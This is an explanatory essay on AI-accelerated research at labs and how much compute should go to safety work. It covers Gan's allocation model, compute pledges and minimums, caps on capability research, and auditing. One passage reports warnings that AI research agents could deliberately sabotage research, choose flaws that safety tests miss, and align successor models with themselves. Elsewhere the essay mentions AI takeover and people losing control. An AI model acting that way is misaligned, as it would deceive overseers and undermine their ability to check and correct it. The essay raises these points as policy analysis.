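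Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes) gives the company's estimates for one week, in which AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute and safety work used about 6%.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A summary by Globaia adds that METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and that most of this comes from AI helping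 researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

People's choices therefore still matter, and some matter more than before. A researcher who directs 50 AI agents and changes topic brings them along, much as Kitcher's laboratory heads bring their students. But this is possible only if a manager supplies the compute.

Agents also avoid several problems that keep people away from safety work, since they don't need citations or years of retraining. Repeating a rival's safety test earns a person little credit, but a lab can tell an agent to do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model has to rerun the analysis behind a published paper and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. The remaining obstacle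 is the lab's incentive to put capability first, which the race models describe.

### Alignment results are harder to check

A computer could check the Navier–Stokes proof, so it didn't matter how many of the 10,000 agents had gone wrong. Alignment research has no such checker. Suppose 10,000 agents each propose a safety method and 1% of the methods work. A test that passes every good method and 5% of the bad ones would pass 595 methods, of which only 100 work. Ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many good methods, but still only about one in six methods that passed would work.

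People would then have to sort through the methods that passed. If each took a week, 595 methods would take one expert more than eleven years. A shortage of people who can judge agents' work would replace the shortage of experienced supervisors.

The agents might also be untrustworthy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that models may become able to sabotage AI research and to align the next model with themselves instead of with people. A test with a 5% error rate on honest mistakes could fail much more often on flaws that a model had chosen because the test misses them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that because alignment is so uncertain, AI must not be left to improve itself without human oversight. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so a company that relies heavily on AI researchers accepts a limit on what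 it should delegate.

AI can help with safety research where a person can check the result. The economist Li Gan, who estimated the losses from haste in a model of three racing labs, used Claude to derive and check algebra and to write simulation code for another study. Gan then checked all of Claude's output.

### Who should give up compute for safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a single lab that divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. More safety research means less of one of the other two, and Gan asks which the lab should reduce.

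Like the race model, this model covers the 18 months before AI surpasses top experts. It again starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe (people permanently losing control of AI) at full speed, or 25% in a lower-risk version. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of the learning comes from activities that need no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

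A regulator limits customers' losses, in the main case to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The table shows what a loss of this size achieves if all the extra compute comes from customers.

| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe, high-risk case | Chance of catastrophe, lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
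| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | 25% |
| Extra safety at a constant rate | 50% | 15% | 35% | 58% | 16% |
| Extra safety early on | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% | 14% |

Safety work does more good when a lab does it early, because nearly all of the danger is still to come and can still be reduced. Customers also give up less, because the lab has fewer chips at that stage and its models are less useful.

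The lab could instead take the compute from capability research. This would delay later milestones, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one but also keeps the lab at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra preparation time outweighs the longer exposure to danger. Once safety has about 15% of compute, taking another percentage point from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than taking it from customers.

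Slowing capability research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that are freed when the research finishes. If customers could use all those chips immediately, their share of compute would jump to 95%. Delay would then do them more harm, so the compute for extra safety work should come from their share from the start. If the freed chips couldn't serve customers, delay would do less harm, and capability research should give up compute as well. The threshold is 63.5%: capability research should contribute if customers' share after it finishes would be lower than that.

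Capability research should also give up compute if it already takes most of it, because losing one percentage point of a large share barely slows it. In Gan's model, this applies when capability research's share is above 64%, however many chips customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The other 73% or more included free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could have been above or below 64%. Gan thinks the accounts are evidence for slowing capability research.

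### What the result depends on

Besides the risk figures, Gan assumed the 50–5–45 split, and that research becomes ten times as fast by the end for the same compute.

The productivity of safety research, like the 75%, comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan set it so that pausing for 12 months at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The estimated benefit of safety compute depends heavily on this choice. With the 40% figure, extra early safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51%. The same work would reduce it to 58% if the pause cut it only to 50%, or to 43% if the pause cut it to 30%.

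These judgements hardly change whether compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers, and neither does the length of the period. The choice depends on capability research's share of compute, how strongly its pace responds to compute, how quickly customers get less out of additional compute, and how much of safety learning needs dedicated compute. If nine tenths of the learning needed none, for example, extra chips would achieve little, while slowing capability research would give all of the learning more time. The compute should then come from capability research in every case.

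The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts. If AI instead stayed as dangerous as it was at that point, and the danger faded only as safety knowledge grew, extra safety work at a constant rate would leave a 99% chance of catastrophe, so the 51% figure is not a forecast.

Still, the model gives a reason to think that 5% for safety is too little, even for people who consider catastrophe unlikely. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 5%, early safety work would roughly halve it, to 2.6%. Customers would give up the same two months of services to avoid 2.4 percentage points of risk instead of 24. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, but two months of services is not much to give up for such a reduction.

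### Pledges, minimum shares and required teams

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The team responsible planned to build an automated alignment researcher. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it never received close to 20%.

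OpenAI's pledge covered only the compute it had secured by 2023, so safety's share of the total could shrink even if the company kept the pledge. If a lab's compute doubled every year, a fifth of its original compute would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

A share of each year's spending avoids this problem. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That category is broader than safety research, and budgets include salaries as well as compute. Even so, a third is more than five times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported.

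By Peirce's rule, if each doubling of compute adds about the same value, a lab that divides its research compute well and gives 6% to safety must think that doubling safety research is worth about a sixteenth as much as doubling capability research. If it gives safety a third, it must think that doubling safety research is worth half as much. A company that counted only its own profits could defend 6%, but a society that took even a modest risk of catastrophe seriously would find that share much harder to defend.

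The AI Futures Project proposes legally requiring labs to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety, which would leave 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, and the group recommends trying levels between 5% and 20% now. A lab could meet the safety minimum partly by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

A cap on compute for capability research would leave companies free to decide how to use the rest of their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on more lasting rules.

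The US government has so far asked labs to commit people, rather than compute, to safety. On 3 December 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal teams to monitor the safety of their models, and to hire outside auditors, by the end of the month. The agreement is voluntary and carries no penalties (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

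Gan notes that the accord behind these deadlines does not require any set amount of compute for safety research. A company could meet the first deadline by giving its existing safety staff a new title. If companies and auditors hire new people instead, they will compete for experienced researchers, whom METR and the UK's AI Security Institute already struggle to find. Monitoring finished models is useful, but it could leave fewer people to work out how to make the next ones safe.

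### When capability work counts as safety

Any minimum for safety research gives companies a reason to relabel capability work as safety work, which some authors already do with their papers. Such relabelling is hard for outsiders to detect, because the company knows far more about each project and much research really does serve both purposes.

Genuine safety work can also speed up capabilities, and this matters more when a rule allows little capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on them. By Gan's formula, cutting capability research from 50% to 5% would stretch the 18 months to about 33. This spillover would reduce the 33 months to about 28, removing a third of the added time. If capability research keeps 50% and safety gets 15%, spillover at the same rate shortens the 18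 months by only about ten days.

A regulator could reduce labs' incentive to pass off capability research as safety work by requiring them to publish what they do with their safety compute. If a lab had to publish the code and results of an experiment that would otherwise put it two months ahead, its rivals could use them too, and it would gain little or no lead. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the work is public, not judge whether each project is about safety.

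But publication may keep labs from doing their most useful safety research. The AI Futures Project worries that a lab would leave its newest models and code out of the experiments for fear of revealing them, so it suggests letting auditors approve exceptions to publication. Publication also doesn't guarantee good work, since a lab with no interest in safety could fill its quota with thousands of easy, pointless tests.

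A cap on capability research needs a definition that companies can't easily get around. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than leave out real capability research. This makes cheating harder, but it would also give managers a reason to avoid safety projects that might count towards the cap, such as new training methods, even if those were the most valuable ones.

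Auditors must also be able to see all of a company's compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research fails without this visibility, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%. With an error that size, auditors also couldn't confirm that a company was meeting a 5% minimum for safety.

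METR's work at Anthropic shows that a willing company may give an auditor extensive access while the public sees little of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted evidence. A legal minimum would need auditors whose findings a regulator could examine in full.

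Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a different kind of limit, which Kaplan discusses. Labs would agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A manager who wanted a more capable model would then have a reason to put resources into safety work first, without anyone having to set its share of compute.

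Pachocki proposes basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The safety milestones would be even harder to define, and companies in a hurry would prefer ones that are easy to pass.
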